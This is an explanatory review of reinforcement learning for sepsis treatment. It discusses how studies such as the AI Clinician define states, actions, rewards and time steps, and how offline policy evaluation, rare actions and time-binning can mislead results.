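# Reliability of reinforcement learning for clinical treatment: reward design, policy evaluation and problem formulation

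## What does it mean to learn a treatment policy from hospital records?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and a new situation, and adjusts its choices to collect as much reward as it can over time. Much of medicine also involves sequences of decisions. A doctor treats a patient, watches what happens and treats again, and the outcome that matters may come days or weeks after the first dose. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, found 21 studies that applied the method to intensive care between 2010 and 2019, 16 of which dealt with drug dosing.

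Most research on reinforcement learning for treatment starts from the stored records of past patients. Researchers hope to learn a rule that would have served these patients better, using thousands of treatment histories, many of them far from ideal. Nobody has treated a patient by the new rule, so researchers have to judge it from the same records, and doing so involves many decisions about how to turn a hospital stay into data.

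### Treatment as a sequence of decisions

Statisticians call a treatment policy a dynamic treatment regime. Wang and Tom (2025), in *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, define it as a sequence of rules $d = (d_1, \ldots, d_K)$, one for each decision point. Rule $d_j$ takes the patient's measurements and treatments up to that point and returns the next treatment. One such rule could be "If blood pressure is still low after two litres of fluid, start a second drug." The optimal regime is the one that would give the best average outcome if the whole population followed it.

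Reinforcement learning usually casts the same problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, write as a tuple of five parts, here $(S, A, P, r, \gamma)$:

- $S$ is the set of states, here the possible conditions of a patient.
- $A$ is the set of actions, here the treatments on offer.
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Liu and colleagues compare it to a prognosis.
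- $r(s, a)$ is the immediate reward.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a later reward counts against an earlier one.

A treatment regime can depend on the patient's whole history, whereas an MDP assumes that the current state is enough to predict what happens next. The state therefore has to include anything from the past that still affects that prediction.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total of discounted rewards for a patient who starts in state $s$ and whose treatment follows $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the same expectation when the next action is $a$ and $\pi$ takes over afterwards. For the best possible policy, the Bellman equation ties the value of each step to the value of the next:

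$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the average value of the states it leads to, assuming every later choice is the best one.

An invented patient shows how the sum runs. She has low blood pressure from a severe infection, and her doctors decide twice, four hours apart, between fluid through a drip and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure mainly by narrowing the vessels. The reward is +100 if she survives and −100 if she dies, with nothing in between, and $\gamma$ is 1 to keep the arithmetic short. At the second decision she will be in one of three states:

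| State at the second decision | Survival with fluid | Survival with vasopressor | Q, fluid | Q, vasopressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure normal, lungs clear | 80% | 90% | 60 | 80 |
| Pressure normal, fluid on the lungs | 50% | 70% | 0 | 40 |
| Pressure still low | 55% | 65% | 10 | 30 |

The calculation starts at the end. A 90% chance of survival gives 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80, and so on down the table. The vasopressor is the better choice in every row, so the three states are worth 80, 40 and 30. Now suppose that fluid at the first decision leads to these states with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and a vasopressor with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Then:

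- Q(fluid first) = 0.2 × 80 + 0.6 × 40 + 0.2 × 30 = 46
- Q(vasopressor first) = 0.6 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.3 × 30 = 61

The optimal policy begins with the vasopressor, even though fluid restores normal pressure more often (80% of the time against 70%). The disadvantage of giving fluid appears only one step later. The two first-step values also depend on what the doctors do next, and would drop to 14 and 39 if they always gave fluid at the second decision.

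Real records do not include these probabilities, so analysts have to estimate them. Wang and Tom set out the conditions that must hold before an observed frequency can stand in for the effect of a treatment. Two of these conditions cause most of the trouble in hospitals. First, every treatment under consideration must have had some chance of being used for every kind of patient history. Second, given the recorded history, the doctor's choice must be unrelated to how the patient would have fared under each option. A doctor who notices mottled skin, doesn't record it, and treats more aggressively because of it violates the second condition.

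### Learning without trying anything

A reinforcement learning program normally learns by trying actions and observing the results. Yu and colleagues note that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that updates a table of Q-values after each step, is guaranteed to reach the optimal values if every pair of state and action keeps recurring without limit and the learning rate is suitable. In intensive care, the program can't try every action, because testing a bad dose would harm a patient. The learning is therefore offline, meaning that the program learns from a fixed set of records and can't add to it.

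This makes the "max" in the Bellman equation dangerous. Suppose the invented patient's doctors have a third option, a large dose of both treatments, in the state with fluid on the lungs. Its true survival rate is 50%, so its true Q-value is 0, but only two patients in the records ever received it and both happened to live (the chance of that is one in four). The Q-value estimated from the records is then 100. Because the equation uses the highest estimate, the state's value rises from 40 to 100. The values at the first decision, four hours earlier, become 82 for fluid and 67 for the vasopressor, so two chance survivals have switched the recommendation from the vasopressor to fluid.

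If both patients had died, the estimate would have been −100, and taking the maximum would have discarded it. Because this step keeps overestimates and discards most underestimates, the values come out too high on average, mainly where there are the fewest records.

Neural networks add to the problem because they return a value for any action, including one that no doctor ever took. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) called the resulting mistake extrapolation error and measured its effect on a simulated hopping robot. They trained two copies of the same algorithm on identical data, but only one controlled the robot while the data were collected. The other copy did much worse in every trial. When the data came only from an expert controller, the learner soon came to favour actions the expert would not have taken, and its value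 estimates diverged. A learner that can act will try an overrated action, get a worse result than predicted and lower its estimate, but a learner limited to existing data cannot make that correction.

Fujimoto and colleagues introduced batch-constrained methods, which let the policy choose only actions that resemble those in the records for similar states. Conservative methods, such as the one in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), add a penalty during training that lowers the Q-values of actions the policy favours but the records do not support. If the penalty is large enough, the policy's estimated value is a lower bound on its true value. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the simplest form of this penalty underestimates values excessively, which Kumar and colleagues offset by raising the values of actions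 that appear in the data. Neither approach provides evidence about treatments that doctors did not give.

### Why sepsis

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. In septic shock, its most severe form, the circulation also fails. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* cites an estimate of 166 million sepsis cases and 21.4 million deaths worldwide in 2021, nearly a third of all deaths. While antibiotics treat the infection, doctors keep blood flowing with intravenous fluids, which fill the vessels, and vasopressors, usually norepinephrine.

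Trials have not settled how much of each to give. Araghi (2026), in *Precision fluid therapy in sepsis*, explains that fluid can do harm because sepsis damages the lining of the blood vessels, so much of the infused volume leaks into the tissues. In patients with shock who responded to a fluid dose, most of the benefit was gone within an hour, while the swelling in the lungs and kidneys remains. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), an international guideline group, suggests at least 30 mL per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, based on evidence it rates as low in certainty, whereas Araghi notes that the European intensive-care society suggests *up to* 30 mL/kg. For patients who still have poor circulation after that amount, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign suggests either a liberal or a restrictive approach, depending on the patient and the hospital.

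The large trials explain the hesitation. Araghi's review reports that in CLASSIC, with 1,554 patients in Europe, 42.3% died within 90 days under restricted fluid and 42.1% under standard care. In CLOVERS, with 1,563 patients in the United States, the figures were 14.0% and 14.9%. ARISE FLUIDS, published in 2026, compared less fluid and early vasopressors with more fluid and later vasopressors, and found no difference in days alive and out of hospital. All three trials compared one fixed strategy with another, and nearly all their patients had already received a lot of fluid. A learned policy would have to do better than either strategy by fitting the dose to the individual patient, and none of the trials tested whether that works.

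Practice varies accordingly. *The Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation* followed 591 patients with suspected sepsis and low blood pressure in 70 hospitals. By 24 hours after enrolment, the middle half of them had received between 3.0 and 5.7 litres of fluid, and 30% had started a vasopressor. Clinicians also disagreed when they all read the same two cases in *Heterogeneity in Responding to Clinical Vignettes Depicting Sepsis*, where a substantial number recommended no initial fluid. This variation makes learning from records conceivable, because the results of different doses can be compared across similar patients, though patients who look similar in the records may not have been.

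### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, October 2018) set the pattern for later studies. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to AI treatment advice, calls it the most prominent example of machine learning for sepsis treatment. The 2018 study used 17,083 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database from one Boston teaching hospital. The patients were all adults with a suspected infection and a score of at least 2 on SOFA, which grades organ failure from 0 to 24, and 18.9% had died within 90 days. The team excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because decisions in those cases no longer aimed at survival and the program should not learn from them.

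For each patient, they collected 48 variables (age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, fluids and drugs received) from 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it. They divided this window into 4-hour steps and averaged or summed the values in each step. They then used k-means, a clustering algorithm, to sort all the steps into 750 groups with similar values, and treated each group as one state. Death and discharge were two additional states.

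The actions form a grid. Komorowski and colleagues gave each treatment five levels, namely none and the four quarters of the range of doses that doctors had actually used:

| Level | Vasopressor, highest dose in the step (µg/kg/min of norepinephrine or equivalent) | Intravenous fluid, total in the step (mL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.001–0.08 | 1–50 |
| 3 | 0.08–0.22 | 50–180 |
| 4 | 0.22–0.45 | 180–530 |
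| 5 | above 0.45 | above 530 |

Five levels of each make 25 possible actions. The only reward came at the end of the record and was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not. The discount factor was 0.99, so a late death counted almost as heavily as an early one.

After defining the states and actions, the team estimated the transition probabilities by counting how often each transition occurred in the training data. They discarded transitions that occurred fewer than five times to guard against the rare-action problem. They then solved the MDP by policy iteration, which starts with a random policy, computes its values, switches each state to the action with the highest estimated value, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

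The guard was only partly effective. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics, reported that more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states, and offered this as evidence of safety. In the other 237 states, almost a third, the policy recommends something doctors did 5% of the time or less.

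The researchers evaluated the policy using weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the policy would have chosen. They built 500 models from different random selections of 80% of the data, scored each on the remaining 20%, and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound. They then tested this model on a second database, from the eICU Research Institute, with 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive-care units across the United States. The database didn't record survival at 90 days, so they used death in hospital instead.

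The headline result from this test was a median estimated value of 84.5 for the learned policy and 56.9 for the clinicians. On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor. Patients in the second database were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have been on them 30% of the time under the policy. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, but the same pattern would appear if the sickest patients tended both to receive unusual doses and to die.

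The two values are easier to compare as death rates. A full record in the second database lasts 72 hours, or 18 steps, so a discount of 0.99 per step shrinks a final reward of 100 to about 84. Hospital mortality there was 16.4%, which corresponds to a value of about 57, almost exactly the clinicians' score. By the same conversion, a value of 84.5 means that practically no one dies. Shorter records change these figures only slightly. CLASSIC and CLOVERS each changed mortality by less than one percentage point, so an estimate of near-universal survival is more plausibly a sign of a problem with the estimate than an accurate forecast. The researchers called for prospective trials in their paper, and in their reply they described the system as a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

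### The choices behind the template

Komorowski and colleagues released their code and database queries, and by March 2019 they knew of well over a dozen preprints that used their sepsis dataset. The standard task in the field has been some version of theirs ever since. But each part of it was a decision, and other researchers, a few before 2018 and many after, have decided differently:

- Which patients to include. *medR* (2026) uses the newer MIMIC-IV database, leaves out hospital stays under 24 hours among others, and ends up with 7,501 patients.
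- How to describe the patient's condition. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, had already worked with continuous measurements in place of clusters.
- Which treatments to consider, and how finely to divide them. *medR* keeps the 5 × 5 grid. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has continuous doses and adds the oxygen supply as a third treatment.
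- How long a step should last. In their reply Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours is "quite coarse" and defended it as a compromise between the data available and the need to follow sudden changes. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) makes the length of the step its whole subject. Elsewhere in intensive care, the studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed used steps as short as 10 minutes, for ventilators, and as long as 24 hours, for prescriptions.
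- What to reward. The reply justified 90-day survival on the ground that treatments which improve blood pressure or urine output in the short run can worsen survival. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* instead rewards a smoothed measure of organ failure.
- Which learning algorithm to use. *medR* replaces policy iteration on a table of counts with batch-constrained Q-learning.
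- How to estimate the policy's value. One study of blood-sugar targets in the review by Liu and colleagues used no importance weights at all. Its authors simulated new patient histories from the estimated transition probabilities and read the expected mortality off a curve.

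## How do the choices of patient state and treatment options change what is learned?

A learned policy can respond only to information in the patient's state and recommend only treatments on its list of actions. Analysts choose both before learning begins. Studies that used nearly the same records and changed only the patient description produced policies with estimated values from about 0 to 0.92, on a scale from −1 to 1.

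### When a snapshot is not enough

In symbols, the Markov assumption that the current state and action are enough to predict the next state is:

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \ldots, s_0, a_0)$$

Whether the Markov assumption holds depends on what analysts include in the patient state $s_t$. A snapshot of vital signs often violates it, because two patients can have the same blood pressure, heart rate and oxygen level at noon after different clinical courses.

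Take 2,000 invented patients with identical readings. Half of them have already received four litres of fluid, and the other half only half a litre. Their doctors know this and choose accordingly:

| Fluid so far | Share given more fluid | Survival with more fluid | Survival with vasopressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four litres | 10% | 60% | 70% |
| Half a litre | 90% | 85% | 75% |

Of the 1,000 patients who get more fluid, 900 had received little before, so 82.5% of the group survive. The vasopressor group has the opposite mix, and 70.5% survive. A program given only the noon readings estimates that fluid raises survival by 12 percentage points and recommends it to everyone. This lowers survival from 70% to 60% among patients who have already had four litres. More records would not correct the error. Previous fluid affected both the treatment and the outcome, so leaving it out of the state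 made it a confounder.

Killian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, point out that most earlier work on treatment built the state from a single time step. When they plotted the first and last measurements of sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, those who died were mixed in with those who recovered. They treat the problem as a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the patient's true condition is hidden and the records contain only incomplete signs of it.

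Missing measurements can carry information about a patient's condition. In *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*, Liang, Pan and Xiong (2026) found that patients in MIMIC-IV who were monitored more intensively were also more likely to die in hospital, presumably because doctors order more tests when they are worried. Data preparation usually fills a gap with the last known value or one from a similar patient, which hides the fact that nobody ordered the test. Liang and colleagues instead include the timing and frequency of measurements in the patient state. However, testing habits vary between hospitals, so the same frequency may mean something different elsewhere.

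### Clusters, raw values and learned histories

Komorowski and colleagues' 750 clusters let analysts count, for example, how many patients in state 212 received a given dose and how many of those went on to state 340. But clustering discards the differences between patients within a cluster. Patients are grouped by overall similarity across 48 variables, so two patients in the same cluster can still differ in the one reading that should decide the dose. The result also depends on how the clustering happened to turn out, and *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used continuous states to keep that source of variation out of its comparisons.

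Using raw continuous variables as the state preserves every reading, but hardly any two patients then share a state, so counting no longer works. A fitted function must instead generalize between patients, which introduces the extrapolation error described earlier. Raw values from a single time step also don't show how a patient's condition is changing. Luo and colleagues joined three consecutive steps, so the state covers 12 hours. This captures recent trends but omits anything older, such as fluid given the day before.

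The third option is to let a neural network summarise the whole history. An encoder $\psi$ turns all measurements $o$ and treatments $a$ so far into a short list of numbers, and a decoder $\phi$ uses that list and the next treatment to predict the next measurements:

$$\hat{s}_t = \psi(o_0, \ldots, o_t, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat{o}_{t+1} = \phi(\hat{s}_t, a_t)$$

Training adjusts both networks until the predictions are close to the recorded values. Analysts then freeze the encoder and use $\hat{s}_t$ as the state for reinforcement learning. The numbers in $\hat{s}_t$ have no clinical names, so a doctor can't check whether they still reflect, for example, the patient's kidney failure. The encoder also keeps whatever helps predict the next readings, which may not be what matters for choosing a treatment.

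Killian and colleagues tested this second concern by training seven encoders on data from 19,418 sepsis patients, using 33 measurements that change over time. Six encoders carried the patient's history forward, and the seventh, a plain autoencoder, encoded each time step separately. The researchers then learned a policy from each encoder's output with batch-constrained Q-learning and scored it by weighted importance sampling (WIS).

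An encoder called the decoupled dynamics module had the lowest prediction error, 0.465, compared with 0.480 for the plain autoencoder and 0.489 for the neural controlled differential equation (CDE). Yet the CDE led to by far the best policy, and the policy from the decoupled dynamics module scored lower than the one from the plain autoencoder. Two simpler history encoders also led to better policies than the plain autoencoder, while three complex ones led to worse policies. History seems to help when the encoder captures it well, but an analyst can't choose the encoder by its prediction error.

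### Returns from 0 to 0.92 on the same patients

Gao (2025), in *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, returned to the same 19,418 patients and asked whether the CDE itself was reliable. A CDE treats the summary $h$ as something that changes continuously as the measurements change:

$$dh(t) = f_\theta(h(t))\, do(t)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is a neural network. A numerical solver adds up the changes, and if $f_\theta$ reacts too sharply, the solver's errors can grow until training breaks down. In an unstable CDE, the error rises on both the training patients and other patients, whereas in ordinary overfitting it keeps falling on the training patients while rising on others.

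Gao saved one encoder from a stable stretch of training and another from after the breakdown, then trained policies on each with identical settings. The WIS return was 0.9195 with the stable encoder and 0.00000032 with the unstable one. The second policy probably matched almost none of the recorded treatments, which left practically no patients to average over. Since the reward is +1 for a survivor and −1 for a death, a return of zero could also mean that half the patients die, but a weighted average of these rewards would be unlikely to fall that close to zero by chance. Gao calls the result a complete failure of value estimation, which is not evidence that the policy is deadly.

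The figure of 0.92 also needs caution, because Gao used the same score to choose the settings and to report the result. Gao searched a grid of 18,432 combinations, picked the one with the best WIS return on the validation patients, and reported that return. Killian and colleagues reported their return on a separate test set. The best of many noisy scores tends to be too high, so part of the gain over the earlier study may come from the selection.

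The same doubt applies to a disagreement between the two studies. Both added a training term that rewards correlation between the encoder's summary and standard severity scores such as SOFA. Killian and colleagues saw no benefit for the policy. Gao got a return of 0.9195 with the term and 0.6381 without it, and attributes the earlier result to training for a fixed length of time regardless of stability. But stability can't be the whole explanation, because when Gao stabilised training by capping the size of each update, the stable period grew slightly, from 42 training rounds to 46, while the return fell to 0.6547.

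Khakharova, Sakizloglou and Lambers (2025), in *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, included history in another way. They represented each patient's stay as a graph, with one node for the patient and one for each four-hour step. Links between steps record the treatment given, and the state at any step is an encoding of the graph up to that point. They compared two graph networks with Killian and colleagues' plain autoencoder. GraphSAGE, which averages over neighbouring nodes, reached a WIS return of 0.75, compared with 0.68 for the autoencoder and just over 0.5 for GATv2, which learns how much to weight each neighbour.

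GATv2 had been the best of the three at predicting the next measurements, so this study also found that better prediction did not bring a better policy. History alone can't explain the ranking, because both graph networks had the full history, whereas the autoencoder had only the current measurements and the last treatment. The ranking also depended on training time. GraphSAGE finished ahead of the autoencoder, but after 350,000 rounds of policy training it was still behind and only starting to improve, while the autoencoder had levelled off.

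In Gao's data 9.2% of patients died, so without discounting, the care they received scores 0.908 − 0.092 = 0.816. Khakharova and colleagues estimate a lower return, about 0.78, for the earlier CDE policy. Their own 18,573 patients came from the same extraction code, but about 6% died, so recorded care would score about 0.88, well above all three of their policies. Only Gao's stable encoder beats recorded care by this calculation. Most of the comparison between encoders therefore ranks policies that look no better than the doctors by the studies' own measure.

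### Treatment that leaks into the state

The state should cover the patient's history, including past treatment, but not the treatment the policy is about to choose. Past treatment and the treatment being chosen are easy to mix up because hospital databases store fluid totals alongside vital signs and laboratory results.

When Luo and colleagues rebuilt the dataset from Komorowski and colleagues' procedure, they removed a variable named "input 4-hourly" from the state because it was part of the action. Suppose a patient receives 600 mL of fluid between noon and four o'clock. The action for that step is the top fluid level, above 530 mL. If the state for the step also contains the 600 mL, it reveals the action, using a total that doesn't exist yet when the doctor has to decide. Every patient with that value received the top level, so the records contain no comparison with the other four levels,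 and their Q-values are pure extrapolation. A model of the doctors' behaviour will also look very accurate, because the state already contains the answer.

Removing all treatment from the state would be the opposite mistake, as the patients with four litres and half a litre show. For learned states, Liang and colleagues similarly prove that if the hidden part of the state evolves independently of the treatment given, changing today's treatment cannot change any later reward in the model. If the only reward comes at the end of the stay, the policy then gets no learning signal for any step before the last. The state for each step should therefore include doses given before the step starts and none given after. Averaging vital signs over the same four hours as the dose causes a subtler leak, which comes from how analysts align the time steps.

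### Turning doses into options

Doctors can set a drip to any rate, but most sepsis studies use the AI Clinician's grid of 25 options, in which each level above zero covers a quarter of the nonzero doses recorded in the dataset. The cut points therefore depend on which patients are in the dataset and how their doctors treated them. In a hospital that gave everyone twice as much fluid, each fluid cut point would double, and "level 4" would mean a larger dose. Keeping the cut points fixed doesn't fully solve this. When Luo and colleagues kept Komorowski and colleagues' cut points but changed which patients they included, the median dose within the levels shifted.

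Dividing the doses into quarters also gives the most detail to the most common doses, which aren't necessarily the ones that matter to the clinical question. The two lowest non-zero fluid levels cover 1 to 180 mL in four hours. The top level begins at 530 mL and has no upper limit, and half the doses in it exceed 950 mL in Luo and colleagues' data. For a 70 kg patient, the guideline amount of 30 mL/kg comes to 2,100 mL within three hours. The American-led and European recommendations described earlier differ on whether that amount should be a minimum or a maximum, but one litre and two litres are the same action on this grid, so a policy that recommends the top level doesn't help settle the dispute.

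Some of the 25 combinations are also very rare. In *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications*, Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) used 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III and found that the lowest level of both treatments made up 27.1% of decisions. The rarest combination probably made up about 0.17%, rather than the 1.9% they report, because they had to multiply it by 23.69 to make all 25 equally common. In Luo and colleagues' list of frequencies, the five rarest combinations together account for 0.9% of decisions, which fits the lower figure.

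A treatment option chosen in 0.17% of 200,000 steps has 340 examples. If these are spread evenly across 750 state clusters, there are fewer than one for every two clusters, so the option's estimated value in a given state is based on one patient or none.

### Three remedies for rare treatments

Conservative algorithms steer the policy away from rare treatment options and towards the ones doctors chose most often. Nambiar and colleagues argue that this is a fault when the common choice is poor. Their main example is type 2 diabetes, with data from 1.3 million clinic visits by 71,863 patients in Singapore, where doctors chose among 13 treatment options. The most common option, leaving the prescription unchanged, made up 64.0% of decisions, and the rarest made up 0.01%. Doctors left the prescription unchanged at 51.2% of the visits where the patient's long-term blood sugar was above target.

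Their remedy is to resample the training data. They draw fewer examples of common actions and repeat examples of rare ones, so that conservative Q-learning penalises the rare ones less. The strongest version makes every action equally frequent. They compared it with simply weakening the penalty, and with a double deep Q-network, a standard algorithm that has no such penalty:

| Policy | Agrees with the doctor | Steps up treatment when blood sugar is above target | WIS score (± spread over three runs) |
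|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100% | 40.3% | −6.7 ± 3.5 |
| Conservative, full penalty | 62.5% | 37.8% | 3.7 ± 1.0 |
| Conservative, weak penalty | 50.7% | 57.5% | 5.5 ± 1.0 |
| Conservative, resampled | 41.3% | 76.1% | 5.7 ± 0.4 |
| Double deep Q-network | 1.5% | 97.5% | −3.1 ± 1.6 |

Resampling made the policy less passive, but its advantage in WIS score over a weaker penalty is well within the spread between runs. Resampling also reduced safety. Under one guideline, patients over 70 should not start a sulphonylurea, a drug that lowers blood sugar. The policy with the full penalty complied in 98.7% of cases, compared with 93.1% for the resampled policy.

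Repeating examples also adds no information. The rarest diabetes option occurred at about 130 visits, about 80 of which would be in the training data, and the strongest resampling increased its share 776-fold. If a few of those patients did well by luck, the algorithm trains on their lucky outcomes hundreds of times. In the sepsis data, resampling shifted recommendations towards the highest doses of both fluids and vasopressors. The case for resampling is weaker there, because doctors may give those doses rarely for the good reason that few patients need them.

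*Factoring* the actions makes better use of the examples that exist. This is the approach of *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2023). In its simplest form, the Q-function is a sum of one part for each treatment:

$$Q(s, a_{\text{fluid}}, a_{\text{vaso}}) = q_1(s, a_{\text{fluid}}) + q_2(s, a_{\text{vaso}})$$

Each state now needs 5 + 5 = 10 values instead of 25, and every patient on the top vasopressor dose helps to estimate $q_2$, whatever fluid they received. The method can also estimate the value of a combination that no doctor has tried. But adding the values means that a vasopressor must have the same effect at every level of fluid. If the drug helps patients whose vessels are full and harms those whose vessels are still underfilled, the ten values cannot represent that difference. This is a serious restriction in sepsis,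 because the balance between the two treatments is much of what doctors want to know.

Continuous doses remove the need to group doses into levels. Luo and colleagues cite *Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment: A Continuous Action Space Solution* (Huang, Cao and Rahmani, 2022) as one of the few studies to have tried this. Such a policy can distinguish one litre from two. But almost no recorded patient received exactly the dose it recommends, so its estimated value depends on how smoothly the fitted function is assumed to change between doses. Luo and colleagues used discrete actions partly because the theory of policy evaluation is better established for them.

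### Different problems under one name

By 2026 there was still no agreed formulation. Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models*, tested a new algorithm on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. They compressed 40 of their 41 clinical variables into 10 principal components, which are the combinations that vary most between records, and added the SOFA score, for a state of 11 numbers. A reading that varies little can disappear in this step even if it matters for treatment. With three levels each of fluids and vasopressors, their policy had 9 options. Set beside four earlier studies that drew on the same hospital's records, the differences are plain:

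| Study | Patients or stays | State | Actions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komorowski and colleagues | 17,083 | One of 750 clusters | 25 | ±100 for survival or death at 90 days |
| Nambiar and colleagues | 18,923 | 44 variables from one step | 25 | ±1 for survival or death within 48 hours of the last step |
| Luo and colleagues | Subset of Komorowski and colleagues' type of cohort | 46 variables from each of three steps | 25 | Three versions, based on death in hospital and severity scores |
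| Gao | 19,418 | 64 learned numbers | 25 | ±1 for survival or death within 48 hours of the last measurement |
| Chen and colleagues | About 12,600 | 10 principal components and SOFA | 9 | Minus the SOFA score at the next step |

The discount factor widens the gap. Komorowski and colleagues used 0.99 per four-hour step, so an outcome a day later keeps 94% of its weight. Chen and colleagues chose 0.7 to emphasise short-term effects, which leaves 12%. Their policy scored −5.33 in a simulator trained on the records, against −5.59 for the clinicians, while Komorowski and colleagues reported 84.5 for their policy and 56.9 for the clinicians. Nobody can convert one pair of scores into the other, because the first concerns organ failure over the next several hours and the second concerns survival at three months.

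## What goes wrong when continuous care is cut into time steps?

A hospital record is a list of events at irregular times. Nurses may note three blood pressures in ten minutes during a crisis and one in two hours when the patient is stable, and a doctor can change a drip at any moment. The usual Markov decision process needs exactly one state and one action per step, so analysts cut the record into windows of equal length. If the record starts at $t_0$ and each window lasts $\Delta t$, window $k$ covers the interval

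$$[\,t_0 + k\Delta t,\; t_0 + (k+1)\Delta t\,)$$

Analysts then reduce everything in the window to one row of data, as Komorowski and colleagues did with their four-hour steps.

Cutting continuous care into time steps is called temporal resampling, or binning. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies that used offline reinforcement learning and found that 43 had resampled their data. Of the other seven, three had data that were already regular, three treated irregular visits as if they were evenly spaced, and only one modelled the actual time between visits.

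Dividing continuous care into time steps raises three problems: which measurements belong with which treatment, how long each step should last, and what happens when a policy learned on a fixed schedule is used for decisions that don't follow that schedule.

### A decision that seems to respond to its own effect

A hypothetical patient's mean blood pressure is recorded at half past every hour. At 08:30 it has fallen to 54 mmHg, and at 09:00 the doctor starts a vasopressor.

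| Window | Readings (mmHg) | Average | Vasopressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 04:00–08:00 | 64, 62, 58, 56 | 60 | None |
| 08:00–12:00 | 54, 68, 72, 74 | 67 | Started at 09:00 |
| 12:00–16:00 | 76, 78, 78, 76 | 77 | Continued |

Three of the four readings in the window came after the doctor started the drug and were high because of it. If the analyst pairs the average with the treatment from the same window, the doctor appears to have started the drug at a pressure of 67, above the usual target of 65. This error, in which a decision appears to respond to a value that it helped cause, is called look-ahead bias.

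The rise from 54 to 74 counts as part of the patient's starting condition, so the drug is credited only with what happens after noon. The starting condition also depends on how well the drug worked. If the drug had failed, the readings might have stayed at 54, and the same decision would have been recorded with a starting pressure of 54. Across many patients, a low average pressure during treatment identifies those who did not respond. These patients are also more likely to die, so a program could learn that vasopressors are dangerous at low pressures, which is when patients need them.

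The correction is to pair each window's summary with the *next* window's treatment:

| Pairing | State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same window | 67 (08:00–12:00) | Start vasopressor | 77 (12:00–16:00) |
| Next window | 60 (04:00–08:00) | Start vasopressor | 67 (08:00–12:00) |

The state now contains only what the doctor could have known by 08:00, and the early rise in pressure counts as a result of the treatment.

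According to Emory University's release on *Off by a beat* by Tang, Yao and colleagues (2026), misalignment affected about 80% of the sepsis papers they reviewed and led to over- or undertreatment in nearly half of patient states. The share of patients affected could differ from the share of states, because some states are much more common than others. The release also reports an effect on mortality, but it comes from a simulation rather than a count of patients harmed.

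The correction creates another problem. The reading of 54 that prompted the doctor to act falls in the same window as the drug, so in the corrected data it appears to be a consequence of the decision. Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens with insulin, using 12,238 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV. They found about 41,400 pairs in which a high glucose reading was followed by an increase in insulin or a low reading by a reduction. The median delay was 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one. Even with one-hour windows, more than 70% of the pairs fell inside a single window, which reversed their apparent order. Longer windows reversed more pairs.

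Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. If window boundaries fall at random, two events 14 minutes apart share a one-hour window 77% of the time and a four-hour window 94% of the time. When doctors respond within minutes, shifting the pairing by one window will therefore usually place the trigger after the decision. A reversed pair isn't always misleading, though. If glucose was already high in the previous window, the state still contains a good reason for the increase.

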